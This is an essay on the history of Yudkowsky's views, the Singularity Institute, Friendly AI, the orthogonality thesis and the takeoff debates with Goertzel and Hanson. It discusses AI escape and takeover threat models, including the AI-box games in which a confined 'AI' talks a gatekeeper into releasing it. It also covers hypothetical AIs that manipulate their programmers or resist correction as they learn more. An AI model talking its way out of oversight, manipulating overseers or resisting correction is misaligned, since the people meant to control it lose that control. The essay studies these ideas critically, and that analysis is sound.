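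In the Principles, Yudkowsky described a thought experiment about the worst case, in which we somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity. He wrote that even this "Shiva-Singularity", named after the Hindu god of destruction, might still be a goal that everyone could share, because to die creating something better seemed to him "significantly less pointless than dying of old age or nanowar". He did not want this outcome, and called it much less attractive than the "Apotheosis" he hoped for, endless growth in mind and experience for every human being. He recommended thinking the worst case through partly so that it would become less frightening.

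It is still the weakest argument in the document. It assumes that the successor would be better, without explaining what "better" means once everyone who might have valued the successor is dead. He suggested that if we were wise enough to understand the issues, we would agree with the superintelligence and commit suicide. That may be so, but one could defend any catastrophe by saying that wiser victims would have approved. A Singularitarian had to share humanity's fate, so he would not profit from the catastrophe, but nobody else had a say.

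Yudkowsky could treat extermination as unlikely because he believed that a superintelligent mind would probably be good. "There was a point where I was sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical," he wrote, and he still thought this "probably true". He marked as "unknown" whether such ethics would look to us like kindness and love. He considered intelligence "the essence of morality", since moral choices are decisions and decisions are made by thinking. This argument still needs to show that a mind that knows what is good will also want it. A smarter mind would presumably understand every argument for kindness better than we do, but it might still not be moved by them, just as a person can master the rules of a religion without believing in it.

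By the April 2001 revision, he had added that, with the invention of Friendly AI, things had become "a bit more complicated". This understated the change, because if somebody has to design an AI's goals so that they stay good for people, intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

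## What was the Singularity Institute founded to do, and what changed Yudkowsky's mind?

Yudkowsky and two others set up the Singularity Institute in July 2000 to build a self-improving AI as soon as they could, and within a year they were saying it had to be Friendly. At first he saw friendliness as a precaution that a good design would include on the way to an early Singularity. In late 2002, by his own account, he realized that the AI he had been proposing since 1997 would have wiped out humanity, and that he did not know how to build one that wouldn't. He decided to write no code until he knew how, but he still intended to build the AI himself.

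### The founding and its purpose

*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the organisation's present name, dates the founding to 27 July 2000, when Yudkowsky was twenty. His co-founders were Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he had met on the Extropians list, and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. The institute started in Atlanta with money from the Atkinses. In the Plan, Yudkowsky had expected to begin on about this scale, with one or two full-time developers. He had noticed that even institutions that seek small public donations typically get 80 per cent of their money from a few large donors, and he hoped that Silicon Valley's millionaires would eventually support the cause.

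Later accounts differ on what the money was for. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, Yudkowsky founded the institute "originally to accelerate the development of artificial intelligence", and it has focused on AI's risks since 2005. But the *Timeline* quotes a different purpose from the institute's tax returns for 2000 to 2006: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

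The two accounts fit different periods, only months apart. American charities file this return after the year it covers, so the first one probably dates from 2001. Yudkowsky later recalled first thinking about protecting people's wishes in 2000, when Atkins was already funding the institute. If his memory is right, the founders first aimed for speed and added friendliness soon afterwards, which makes the date of 2005 about four years too late.

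For a while nobody at the institute saw much tension between the two aims. In April 2001 it received tax-exempt status, which let donors deduct their gifts. Yudkowsky announced this in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice published by the Foresight Institute, and wrote that the institute was analysing seed AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity, and beginning to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects". Its long-term purpose was to implement the Singularity directly. So the institute was already urging caution on other AI projects while planning a more dangerous one itself.

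### A private seed AI

Around the time of the founding, Yudkowsky gave up the open-source industry described in the Plan as his main strategy. He had first published a technical design, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, in 1998. He rushed out a second version in May 2000, in time for a Foresight Institute gathering, and expanded it that September. Working on the design persuaded him that a private team might be able to build the AI alone, and by September he had declared large parts of the Plan obsolete. The team would now take one seed AI through three stages, with the industry as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder than he expected.

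This was a faster and cheaper plan, but it gave up the outside programmers who might have caught a mistake. On the Extropians list in April 2001, Adrian Tymes urged Yudkowsky to publish his development notes, even incomplete ones. Tymes had once posted some calculations for a plasma engine and had noticed the errors in them only after posting. He thought that someone who keeps a design in his own head can easily persuade himself that it is better organised than it is. (Yudkowsky recalled in 2008 that he had still believed in full information-sharing in 2001. Tymes's complaint suggests that he did not always practise it.)

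Tymes also thought that a sudden burst of publicity might be the project's only chance for years. If Yudkowsky used it well, the result could be a Singularity with Friendly AI around 2005 to 2010, and if he used it badly, one with unfriendly AI around 2030 or later. Tymes gave this a single-digit percentage chance at best. He treated the early Singularity as the safe one, presumably because the people who cared about friendliness were the ones working on it at the time, and after a delay, others would be doing the work. Yudkowsky later came to fear an early Singularity far more than a late one.

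The institute also kept one part of the old plan for a time. On 23 July 2001, less than six weeks after publishing its main work on friendliness, it formally launched Flare, the programming language in which Yudkowsky had wanted to write his AI. The programmer Dmitriy Myshkin led the work. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a repost of an older Wikipedia article, lists Python, Java, Lisp, Perl and Haskell among Flare's inspirations and says the effort lapsed as the institute concentrated on Friendly AI. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003.

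### Creating Friendly AI

The main work on friendliness, Yudkowsky's nearly 300-page *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, by any AI advanced enough to make plans in the real world. This definition includes AIs far beyond the human level, so Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that relies on the AI being stupid or believing something false. Such a safeguard might work well for a while, but it would fail as the AI improved.

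He also thought designers should assume that nobody could hold the AI by force. In 2002 he tried this out by playing an AI locked in a box, while another person played a gatekeeper who could decide whether to release it. Nathan Russell let him out in March, and David McFadzean did so in July. Yudkowsky did not publish the conversations, and two games are a very small sample. Still, Vinge had expected a machine to talk its way out by being much cleverer than its captors, and Yudkowsky managed it twice as a human.

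If confinement fails, the AI has to have the right goals, and Yudkowsky knew that these were hard to write down. His quick summary of what he hoped for was "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he said that it was meant for humans and would not make sense to a young AI. He discussed a sceptic's example in which someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and the AI turns the whole Solar System into computers to work on it, killing everyone. Yudkowsky answered that the example frightens people only because everyone who hears it, including the sceptic, can tell that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. If an AI could fully understand whatever in people's heads lets them make such judgements, it might not need a perfect definition of friendliness.

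Two of the work's ideas were meant to get an AI into that position. One is external reference semantics, in which the AI treats what the programmer wrote as evidence about a goal that exists outside the program. That goal is roughly what the programmer was trying to say, and the AI expects to find mistakes in what was written. In an ordinary program, the goal is whatever the programmer wrote.

Suppose, for illustration, that programmers tell an AI to keep hospital patients free of pain. The AI considers two readings. It gives a probability of 80 per cent to "remove pain by any means" and 20 per cent to "remove pain in ways the patients would accept". It then proposes to sedate everybody permanently, and the programmers are horrified. If horror has a 5 per cent chance under the first reading and a 95 per cent chance under the second, Bayes' rule gives the second reading a new probability of

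(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.19 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 83 per cent.

The AI drops the plan. If its goal had been fixed as "remove pain by any means", it would have learned only that its programmers were likely to interfere. With external reference, a correction helps the AI do what it is already trying to do, so it has no reason to resist.

This improves on a list of rules, but the AI still needs a correct rule for what its evidence is evidence *of*. If the rule in effect makes the goal "whatever the programmers approve of", the AI can succeed by manipulating the programmers. The AI also has a reason to accept correction only while it thinks the programmers know something it doesn't, and that reason would weaken as it learned more.

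Under the other idea, causal validity semantics, the AI examines how it came to have its goals. If it discovers that a goal came from a typing error or a false belief, it stops treating that goal as authoritative. An imaginary planet that Yudkowsky used elsewhere in the work illustrates this. The planet is politically divided between Dexters, who want everyone to drive on the right, and Sinisters, who want everyone to drive on the left. Both want to save lives, and each believes its own rule prevents more accidents.

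If a Sinister programs the traffic computer to send cars to the left, the computer traces the instruction back to his wish to prevent deaths and his belief that driving on the left is safer. If the figures show that driving on the right is safer, the computer disobeys the instruction and sends cars to the right, because he wanted to prevent deaths.

This works because the dispute is purely factual. But most human values, traced back far enough, come from upbringing or natural selection, which are neither true nor false. The AI then needs a standard for telling good causes of values from bad ones, and that standard must also come from somewhere. Yudkowsky hoped the AI could learn it from people. He wrote that a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. If a later researcher wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier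 AI*, the AI would redesign itself accordingly.

Yudkowsky was careful about mistakes in what the programmers wrote, but he assumed more about the AI itself. He assumed it would start with the right attitude to correction, keep that attitude while rewriting its own code, and become good enough at philosophy for people to trust its judgement above their own. He still opposed regulation. He said that failure could have consequences as large as success and that the future of humanity was at stake, but this did not lead him to slow down.

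### A wish to stay alive

Yudkowsky described what happened next in a series of blog essays in the autumn of 2008. He wrote about his past selves in the third person, with names like "Eliezer1997", and treated most of them severely. He meant the essays to teach readers how a clever person can go wrong. They are the fullest account of his change of mind, but he wrote them up to eight years after the events. He admitted that he could hardly bear to reread his old work and was not sure of the order of events, or even the years. His account is therefore worth comparing with what he and others wrote at the time.

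Yudkowsky had originally argued that he could ignore the possibility that life is meaningless when deciding what to do, because it cancels out. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he identified the step he had missed. He had taken "right" to mean something that would compel any mind to act. If no such universal reason existed, he had concluded, then nothing mattered, so he left that case out of the decision.

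In 2000 Yudkowsky noticed that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them "even if life is meaningless", a problem he described in *That Tiny Note of Discord*. Anyone with this preference had a reason to oppose his project and support one that would respect it, even if there is nothing right about respecting people's preferences in a meaningless world. This was a legitimate conflict of interest over the Singularity, which he had been proud of proving impossible.

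Yudkowsky thought particularly of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and probably did not want to die. It seemed wrong to let Atkins support the project out of kindness if it might not be doing what he thought it was. Yudkowsky also liked his theory to be perfect and wanted to fix the flaw. These reasons, much more than fear of extinction, led him to start working out a backup morality in case superintelligences did not derive their own motives from pure logic.

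Yudkowsky's messages from the time suggest that he saw the danger earlier than this story implies. In September 1998, two years before the institute existed, he told the Extropians in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998) that he was still sure the "Powers", his word for superintelligences, would be ethical. But he was no longer sure that this would stop them from "taking us apart for spare atoms". He was willing to accept a painful death for himself, the people he loved and the whole human race. He wrote that his commitment to the Singularity was "fairly unaffected" as the probabilities of these outcomes varied between 0 and 90 per cent.

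In 2008, Yudkowsky thus understated how much he had foreseen when he was younger, and perhaps made himself seem more innocent than he had been. In 1998 he knew that superintelligence might kill everyone, and he had decided that this should not change his plans. He could accept extinction because he was certain that something greater would follow it. While Yudkowsky was still certain of this, Nick Bostrom told him he was not at all sure that a superintelligence must be moral. Yudkowsky replied that there would be a real problem if it wasn't, but that he saw no way to find out except by trying.

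The work on a backup morality slowly weakened this certainty. Yudkowsky could admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, then 20 per cent, because he now had a plan for that case. The drawback was that he never had to reconsider everything at once. He gave up the open-source project, but he repeated his old arguments against banning technology and still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money.

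### The device in the story

According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, science fiction that Yudkowsky was trying to write finally changed his mind. In April 2002 he had announced a draft of a long paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. In it he contrasted evolution, which is blind and tests everything in the real world, with intelligence, which can look ahead and test things in the imagination. A reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether his design for an AI was too close to a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a "Completely Alien Mind Design" would probably be too hard for human engineers to build, since they wouldn't understand what they were making.

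In the unfinished story, a strange physical effect forced certain outcomes to occur. If outcome C had to happen, then B, which led to C, had to happen first, and so did A, which led to B. The effect steered events towards particular results, as people and natural selection do, though it did not think and had not evolved. With three examples to compare, Yudkowsky concluded that each is an "optimization process", which "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

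The change removed the assumption that an AI would grow wiser as it grew cleverer. That assumption comes naturally when people hear that a machine has a goal, because they tend to imagine a person who wants something and might later reconsider. Nobody expects a law of physics to reconsider the outcome it produces. Once Yudkowsky thought of an AI as a peculiar law of physics, he saw no reason why making it more powerful should make it kind.

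He then reconsidered the AI he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, so far as the design was coherent, it would have turned everything within its reach into all-purpose tools: "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". He didn't explain why, but a machine that has to discover its purpose would probably first collect whatever is useful for any purpose, and keep collecting if there were no purpose to discover.

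In 1998, Yudkowsky had asked whether it was so terrible for humanity to die "giving birth to something greater". He now saw that humanity could die without anything of value taking its place, which was worse than the outcome he had accepted then.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dated this to late 2002 and wrote that he then had to say "I'm not ready" and stop. He found this hard partly because of status. People in his field respected anyone who had code, or who claimed to be ready to write some once funded, but had little respect for someone who said he intended to build a general AI and didn't yet know how.

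Yudkowsky explained that he had not stopped earlier because he "did not realize, on a gut level, that Nature was allowed to kill me". He had compared his project with its rivals and argued that it was the best one available. But in the essay he wrote that he was not "being graded on a curve", and that even the best project in the world could kill everyone if its design was wrong. He made a similar point about ignorance, writing that people can find many clever arguments for stepping on ground that may contain a landmine, but that these sound much less clever to someone who can see where the mine is.

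Other evidence broadly supports the order of events but leaves the timing uncertain. In *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby date the "final catastrophic enlightenment" to 2003. A reader who had followed him at the time thought it had mostly happened about a year earlier than he said, and remembered feeling intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out. The reader may have been thinking of when Yudkowsky began to take the problem seriously in public, which came before the decision to stop.

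A message Yudkowsky wrote on 9 December 2002 makes the break look less complete. He said he would like to see organisations work on improving human intelligence, and would give them all his ideas if someone could find at least a hundred million dollars a year. Since nobody was likely to, the institute would continue with AI, and meanwhile "Moore's Law goes on ticking". Another reader, who quoted the message in 2008, could not tell whether it came before or after the realisation. If it came after, he had stopped coding but still felt that time was short. Records from 2003 fit the essays better. In an April update to SL4 he mentioned plans for a book on rationality that would attract talented people to the institute, and Flare was over by the end of the year.

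### Why intelligence need not bring good goals

His conclusion is now called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. ("Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point can be high on one axis and anywhere on the other.) Yudkowsky's picture of an optimiser in *My Naturalistic Awakening* supplies most of a four-premise argument for the thesis.

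1. An intelligent machine has a model of the world, which predicts what is likely to happen if it takes each possible action.
2. It also has a ranking of outcomes, called a utility function, and it chooses the action with the best expected result.
3. Making the machine more intelligent means giving it better predictions or letting it consider more actions, and neither changes the ranking.
4. A designer can put almost any ranking in the machine.

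The first two premises together make up the rule Yudkowsky had called "navigation" in the Plan and recommended to people. He had not applied the rule to the machine, because he expected it to find the right values for itself.

Suppose two machines with the same model of the world both predict that melting down a hospital's beds would produce a million paperclips and leave a thousand patients without treatment. If one ranks outcomes by patients treated and the other by paperclips made, the first will leave the beds alone and the second will melt them down, and neither has made an error that better information would correct. Bostrom (2003) made the same point in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* with a superintelligence whose top goal is making paperclips, which became the standard example.

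Moral realists, who think some things are good or bad whatever anyone believes, have a serious objection. They argue that a machine clever enough to discover the laws of physics should also be able to discover that suffering is bad, because it would be strange if general intelligence worked on every subject except morality. Evolution seems to offer a precedent. It shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but people used those brains to work out that they should care about strangers, and some decide to have no children.

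A defender of orthogonality can grant that there are moral truths and that the machine will find them. The machine would add them to its model and know that suffering is bad in the same way that it knows the melting point of steel, but this knowledge would affect its behaviour only if its ranking already gave some weight to doing good. The realist can answer that anyone who really understood that suffering is bad would be moved to prevent it, so an unmoved machine has only learned which things people *call* bad. But a machine that lacked moral understanding in this demanding sense could still predict everything we do, including our arguments about ethics, and still take the beds.

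The precedent from evolution is also weaker than it looks. Natural selection gave people sympathy, shame and a sense of fairness because these helped them live in groups. Reasoning then extended those feelings to strangers. A mind that started without such feelings would have nothing for reasoning to extend. A machine that cared only about paperclips would also have a reason to avoid acquiring these feelings, since a future version that cared about patients would make fewer paperclips.

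The realist's best remaining option is to deny premise 3 and hold that recognising a moral truth changes what a fully rational mind wants. If that is true, orthogonality fails at high levels of intelligence. Nobody has shown how this would work in a machine that chooses by the rule above, and the rule includes no step at which it could happen.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay debated whether intelligent machines have to follow the rule at all. A reader who wrote as Roko argued that not every mind is an optimiser of this kind, and that his own was not. He gave the example of a program that outputs A, then B, then A again, for ever. In a world with only two states, A and B, no fixed ranking of those states explains why the program keeps changing from one to the other. Shane Legg, an AI researcher, replied that one could give the highest value to a history in which A and B alternate. Roko answered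 that if rankings can apply to whole histories, then anything counts as an optimiser, and describing something as one is uninformative.

Roko had a point. If every possible mind fits the scheme trivially, then fitting it doesn't show that a mind's goals are a separate part that stays the same while the rest improves. In people, goals are clearly mixed up with the rest of the mind. Yudkowsky accepted that humans do not maximise expected utility, but he thought that "the insight is the insight". He is right to the extent that the thesis is a claim about what is possible, so it only needs some superintelligent designs to work this way. If even one superintelligent paperclip machine could be built, then superintelligence does not guarantee goodness.

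For the same reason, it does not show that a real superintelligence would probably be dangerous. Yudkowsky based that conclusion on a further claim about "the smallness of the target". He argued that very few of the possible rankings would leave humanity alive and well, so someone who builds an AI without understanding its goals is like someone who expects to win the lottery. But builders try to choose good goals, and the argument would be decisive only if they chose at random. How dangerous AI is therefore depends a great deal on how well they can give it the goals they intend. In 2002 Yudkowsky thought that nobody, including himself, could do this yet.

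### What the AI should want

In May 2004, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) revised the part of his theory that dealt with what a Friendly AI should try to achieve. He first called the idea "Collective Volition". His change of mind also led him to think it would be more accurate to call the AI a "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process". He did not consider the matter closed. He joked that the text should stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added that it had taken two days.

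The idea begins with the difference between what people ask for and what they want. Suppose a woman asks for a ticket for the nine o'clock train because she needs to be in Leeds by noon, and she doesn't know that the train no longer stops there. A helpful clerk would consider what she would ask for if she knew the timetable, since that is a better guide to what she wants. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should do something similar for all of humanity, by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. The AI should act on those improved wishes where they agree and hold back where they conflict.

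The proposal addresses his worry from 2000 that if a few programmers put their own values into the first superintelligence, everyone else would have a reason to fight them for control of it. There would be much less to fight over if the AI instead followed what humanity as a whole would want. The proposal is also a marked change from the Plan, which left such decisions to whoever understood the AI best.

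It has obvious difficulties. People's improved wishes might not agree on anything important, in which case the AI would do very little. The result may also depend on how the AI does the improving. A person may want different things after learning a great deal and thinking for a thousand years than after thinking for an afternoon, and somebody has to decide which version to consult. The AI could ask the improved people how far to go, but it would need to improve them by some amount before it could ask, so the programmers, not humanity, would still make that choice.

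People alive today might also dislike the outcome, and the theory gives them no obvious way to refuse it, because the AI is supposed to know what they would say on reflection. This reasoning is uncomfortably close to the argument in the Principles that wiser people would agree to their own extermination. The important difference is that in 2000 Yudkowsky was ready to accept whatever values a superintelligence arrived at, while in 2004 he wanted it to start from human ones.

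He still planned to build it, but he wanted to solve the problem of friendliness before writing the code. Until 2006, the institute's tax returns listed its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and the April 2003 update that mentioned the book also said the institute needed bright programmers. The public campaign to halt everyone's work on advanced AI was still about twenty years away.

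One reader of the 2008 essays objected that a person who tries to make an AI friendly without a concrete design will probably miss something important, and that someone else would build a powerful AI before the theory was finished. In that case Yudkowsky would lose the race he had been trying to win since 1999. Another reader replied that getting there faster is pointless unless you know your plan leads somewhere good.

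## Who on the same mailing lists rejected the turn to safety, and why?

Several people who had argued with Yudkowsky on the Extropians list or SL4 heard his new view early, sometimes from him in person, and rejected it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks people will learn how to make AI safe by building early versions and teaching them. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could get far enough ahead of the others to take over the world. Max More, who founded the Extropians, objects to restricting a technology because of harm that nobody has yet seen. These objections partly conflict, since Goertzel now expects the kind of sudden takeoff that Hanson has spent years arguing against.

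### Goertzel's joyful AI

Goertzel trained as a mathematician and found the Extropians in the late 1990s. He told Shapira in a 2026 interview, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that the group's right-wing libertarians annoyed him, but there was nowhere else to argue about thinking machines. He was already running Webmind, a New York company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to think about any subject as people do. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky visited Webmind in 2000 to persuade the company to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. Yudkowsky also showed him Flare, his own AI language. Goertzel was recalling this some 25 years later, but his account fits the institute's 2001 announcement that it had begun to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects.

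Goertzel published *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* in February 2004, three months before Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Goertzel (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should value happiness, growth and choice, a combination he called "Voluntary Joyous Growth". An AI that maximised happiness alone might turn the universe into one enormous wave of pleasure, with no thought or variety left in it, so he added growth, by which he meant more patterns and more complex ones. He added choice because an AI with only the first two goals could probably make something happier and more complex than humans out of the same matter, and so might well replace them.

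The protection is weaker than it sounds, because the AI would weigh choice against the other two values. When two beings wanted incompatible things, it would side with the one whose choice led to more happiness and growth, so humans would tend to lose disputes with a happier and faster-growing mind. Goertzel wrote that he had a "very strong personal bias" in favour of humanity's survival, but that a legacy of joyous growth mattered more than whether the species lasted for millions of years.

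His main complaint against Friendly AI was technical. An AI that repeatedly rewrites itself may lose some of its goals, and he suspected that anything as messy and specific as human decency would be among the first lost. He thought an abstract principle was more likely to survive, especially if it was an "attractor", a pattern that many different systems tend to settle into. He called this an intuition and wanted to test it on simple self-modifying AIs. At this point he was more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about whether an AI's concern for humans could last.

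By the same reasoning, a lust for power would survive, because it is simple and abstract. Goertzel granted this but thought that somebody would probably have to program it in first. Yudkowsky's side can reasonably answer that an AI doesn't need to love power to collect it, because energy, materials and computers help with almost any goal, including joyous growth.

In 2004, Goertzel rejected the institute's theory of safety but did not rule out a halt to AI development. He saw two ways forward. "AI Buddha" would be a self-improving AI devoted to joyous growth. "AI Big Brother" would be only slightly smarter than people, built to stay as it was and to stop anyone from developing technology that could destroy the world. He preferred AI Buddha but proposed postponing the decision while researchers studied AIs below the human level "as rapidly, intensely and carefully as possible" and explained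 the results to the public. If self-modifying AI then looked too dangerous, they would build AI Big Brother and proceed very slowly. If the risk looked acceptable, they would build AGI as fast as they could.

### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel still worked with the Singularity Institute. In 2008 the institute and his company Novamente paid to start OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. He took the title of Director of Research, but OpenCog was the only institute research he directed. (He later dated the job to the early 2000s, but his 2010 account is closer to the events.) The relationship faded after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as the institute's leader. The institute eventually decided that OpenCog no longer fit its focus, and Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser.

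In October 2010 Ben Goertzel explained the disagreement in a blog post about "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea". The IEET, a transhumanist think tank, also carried the post. Commenters on an earlier post had told him they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that it didn't kill everybody. He described the Scary Idea as the claim that anyone who advances towards AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He said he had never seen a clear argument for this, so he put one together from four premises.

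1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible, though he was not convinced.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could quickly turn into something with little respect for them. He doubted this. Human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms, which suggested to him that they are fairly robust.
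3. A hard takeoff, a leap to superintelligence within days or months, is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it. He thought such a leap was possible, but very unlikely until an AI had obviously shown the intelligence of a very clever human. He expected the approach to that point to be fairly gradual.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably Friendly design will probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist. He thought nobody knew the odds, which would depend on features of the AI that experiments had yet to reveal.

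His answer partly misses the point of the second premise. People who worry about fragile values mainly fear that programmers will never get good values into an AI, because they underestimate how complicated those values are and settle for a crude substitute. They worry less that an AI will start with good values and drift. The variety of human values doesn't support his answer much either, since all of it occurs among creatures with nearly the same brain.

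His objections to requiring a proof of safety were stronger. A proof about a computer program applies to a physical machine only if our physics is right, and nobody knows how to turn "safe" or "friendly" into a precise mathematical goal. He also suspected that any mind with limited computing power has to be somewhat unpredictable. His own design for a provably safe AGI, called GOLEM, needed far too much computing to be practical. These are good reasons to think the institute was asking for something unattainable, but they give no reason to think an AI without a proof would be safe. Someone who accepted the institute's other premises could conclude that nobody should build AGI at all.

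Goertzel wanted to build artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot butlers, study their ethics along with their thinking, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then choose to go ahead, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny", a milder Big Brother that would watch over everyone. The plan depends heavily on his answer to the third premise, because researchers can learn from a badly behaved toddler and do better next time only if AIs improve gradually. But a toddler can also mislead them, since a weak machine may behave well only because it has no chance to behave badly.

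Goertzel also thought the institute was ignoring the harm done by waiting. When a commenter compared going ahead without certainty to committing the Holocaust, he replied that, by the same logic, people who refused to build a beneficial AGI because of speculative fears were "killing my grandma". Yudkowsky had made much the same argument about his own grandparents in 2000.

Goertzel named Hanson, Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil as other knowledgeable people who had encountered the Scary Idea and not accepted it. Bostrom's place on this list is doubtful, since he had already published the paperclip example. The dispute remained friendly. In January 2012 the institute's new director, Luke Muehlhauser, opened a public dialogue with Goertzel by listing views they shared. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), they agreed that involuntary death is bad and avoidable, that people can improve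 themselves by merging with technology, and that humanity is on a risky course in any case.

### Raising mind children

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at the institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Goertzel had published a reply by the start of October. John Clark, who had been on a mailing list with Yudkowsky and Goertzel in the late 1990s, told another list that he agreed with almost everything in Goertzel's reply (Clark 2025, *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*).

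In the reply, Goertzel mostly attacks the first of the four premises, the one he had found most plausible in 2010. He now says that a random mind may well be indifferent to humans, but that people will instead build "mind children", which start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. He also argues that intelligence and values go together in practice, since mammals are generally more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and humans extend their sympathy further than most other mammals do. He told Shapira that the orthogonality thesis was probably true in principle but "very dishonest and misleading", because what matters is which combinations of intelligence and goals are likely to occur.

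This is a fair answer to anyone who treats an AI's goals as if they were picked at random. The animal examples are weaker, since mammals got their sympathy from natural selection, which does not shape a machine. And a non-random choice of mind is reassuring only if it is accurate enough. A commenter under Goertzel's essay pointed out that the book's claim is narrower than he made it sound, since it concerns a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current technologies". Goertzel thinks that today's large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are a poor basis for AGI and for moral agency. He is building a system with a different design, called Hyperon.

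By 2026 he had given up much of his doubt about the hard takeoff. He told Shapira that he expected AGI around 2029 and a massive increase in its abilities within six to twelve months after that. He thought an AGI could make itself ten or a hundred times more efficient just by rewriting its own software, and would then redesign its chips. He allowed as long as six months only because a sensible AGI might be cautious about modifying itself.

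A faster takeoff leaves less time to learn from mistakes, so Goertzel needs some other reason for confidence. He says he has found a mathematical argument that a compassionate AI of the right design would probably stay compassionate as it modified itself. In his 2004 essay, he had only hoped that joy, growth and choice would last. But the argument works for minds with enough intelligence and computing power to simulate the effects of a change before making it, and he could not extend it to a system barely at the human level. He said separately that the most dangerous period would be between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, so his argument covers a stage he considers less dangerous. He had also tried to show that an AI that started out nasty would become kind, but admitted that he had not convinced himself.

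Goertzel relies on upbringing for the early stage. He has five children and said it is not that hard to raise a child to be warm and loving. Liron Shapira, the interviewer, who takes Yudkowsky's side, replied that it is difficult to tell how much of a child's compassion was built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity has to be there first, and said engineers would have to design it into an AI. Most of the problem that the comparison with children seemed to remove therefore remains, though Goertzel considers it no harder than other major feats of engineering.

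Goertzel's own early experiments support both men's views a little. OmegaClaw, an agent his team built from a language model, logical reasoning and a long-term memory, can rewrite its code while it talks to its user. It sometimes misunderstands what the user wants and does the wrong thing, and occasionally it changes its code so badly that it stops working. The team then had it test changes on a copy of itself first. This is the learning by experiment that Goertzel recommended in 2010. The approach has worked so far because, as he says, the system is not smart enough to be dangerous.

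Goertzel also relies on spreading AI among many owners. He argues that AI is less likely to pick up one group's narrow goals if thousands or millions of people help to build and govern it. He fears an AGI controlled by Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin more than he fears many small projects. Shapira couldn't see what would keep the peace if everyone had superhuman power. Goertzel answered that superintelligent machines could exchange thoughts directly and would cooperate far better than people, in something between a mind and a society. He calls this a "mindplex", a word he says Yudkowsky invented for him, probably on SL4.

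When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, Goertzel answered "π percent", since he thinks nobody can estimate it. He also said that if he had a dial that would double the speed of everyone's AI research, he would turn it up, partly because he expects his own group to finish first and doubling everyone's speed would not change the order.

### Hanson and the brain in the basement

Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about takeoff since 1998. In 2008 they argued about it at length on a blog they shared, and the institute later published the exchange as a book, along with a live debate from 2011. Hanson thought change could be fast. He had extrapolated from earlier economic transitions to a future in which the world economy might double every month. But he doubted that one small team would end up with most of the gains.

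*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) begins with UberTool, an imaginary company that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

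Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea, and doubted that travelling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped him much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson also listed conditions that keep a winner from getting too far ahead, such as shared standards, suppliers who profit from the winner's success, and information leaks that let rivals copy one another. He thought such leaks explained why farming and industry had spread their benefits more widely than earlier breakthroughs.

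Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

A made-up example shows how much depends on this addition. Suppose a hundred projects each find one improvement a month and share them all, while another project works in secret. After ten months, every project in the group has 1,000 improvements. If the secretive project also finds one a month, it has ten. But if each month's improvements make it twice as good at finding the next, so that it finds 1, then 2, then 4 and so on, it has 1,023 after ten months, and a month later it has nearly twice as many as the others. If the doubling stops at 16 a month, however, it never catches up. Hanson expected the growth to level off, as it nearly always had in loops of this kind.

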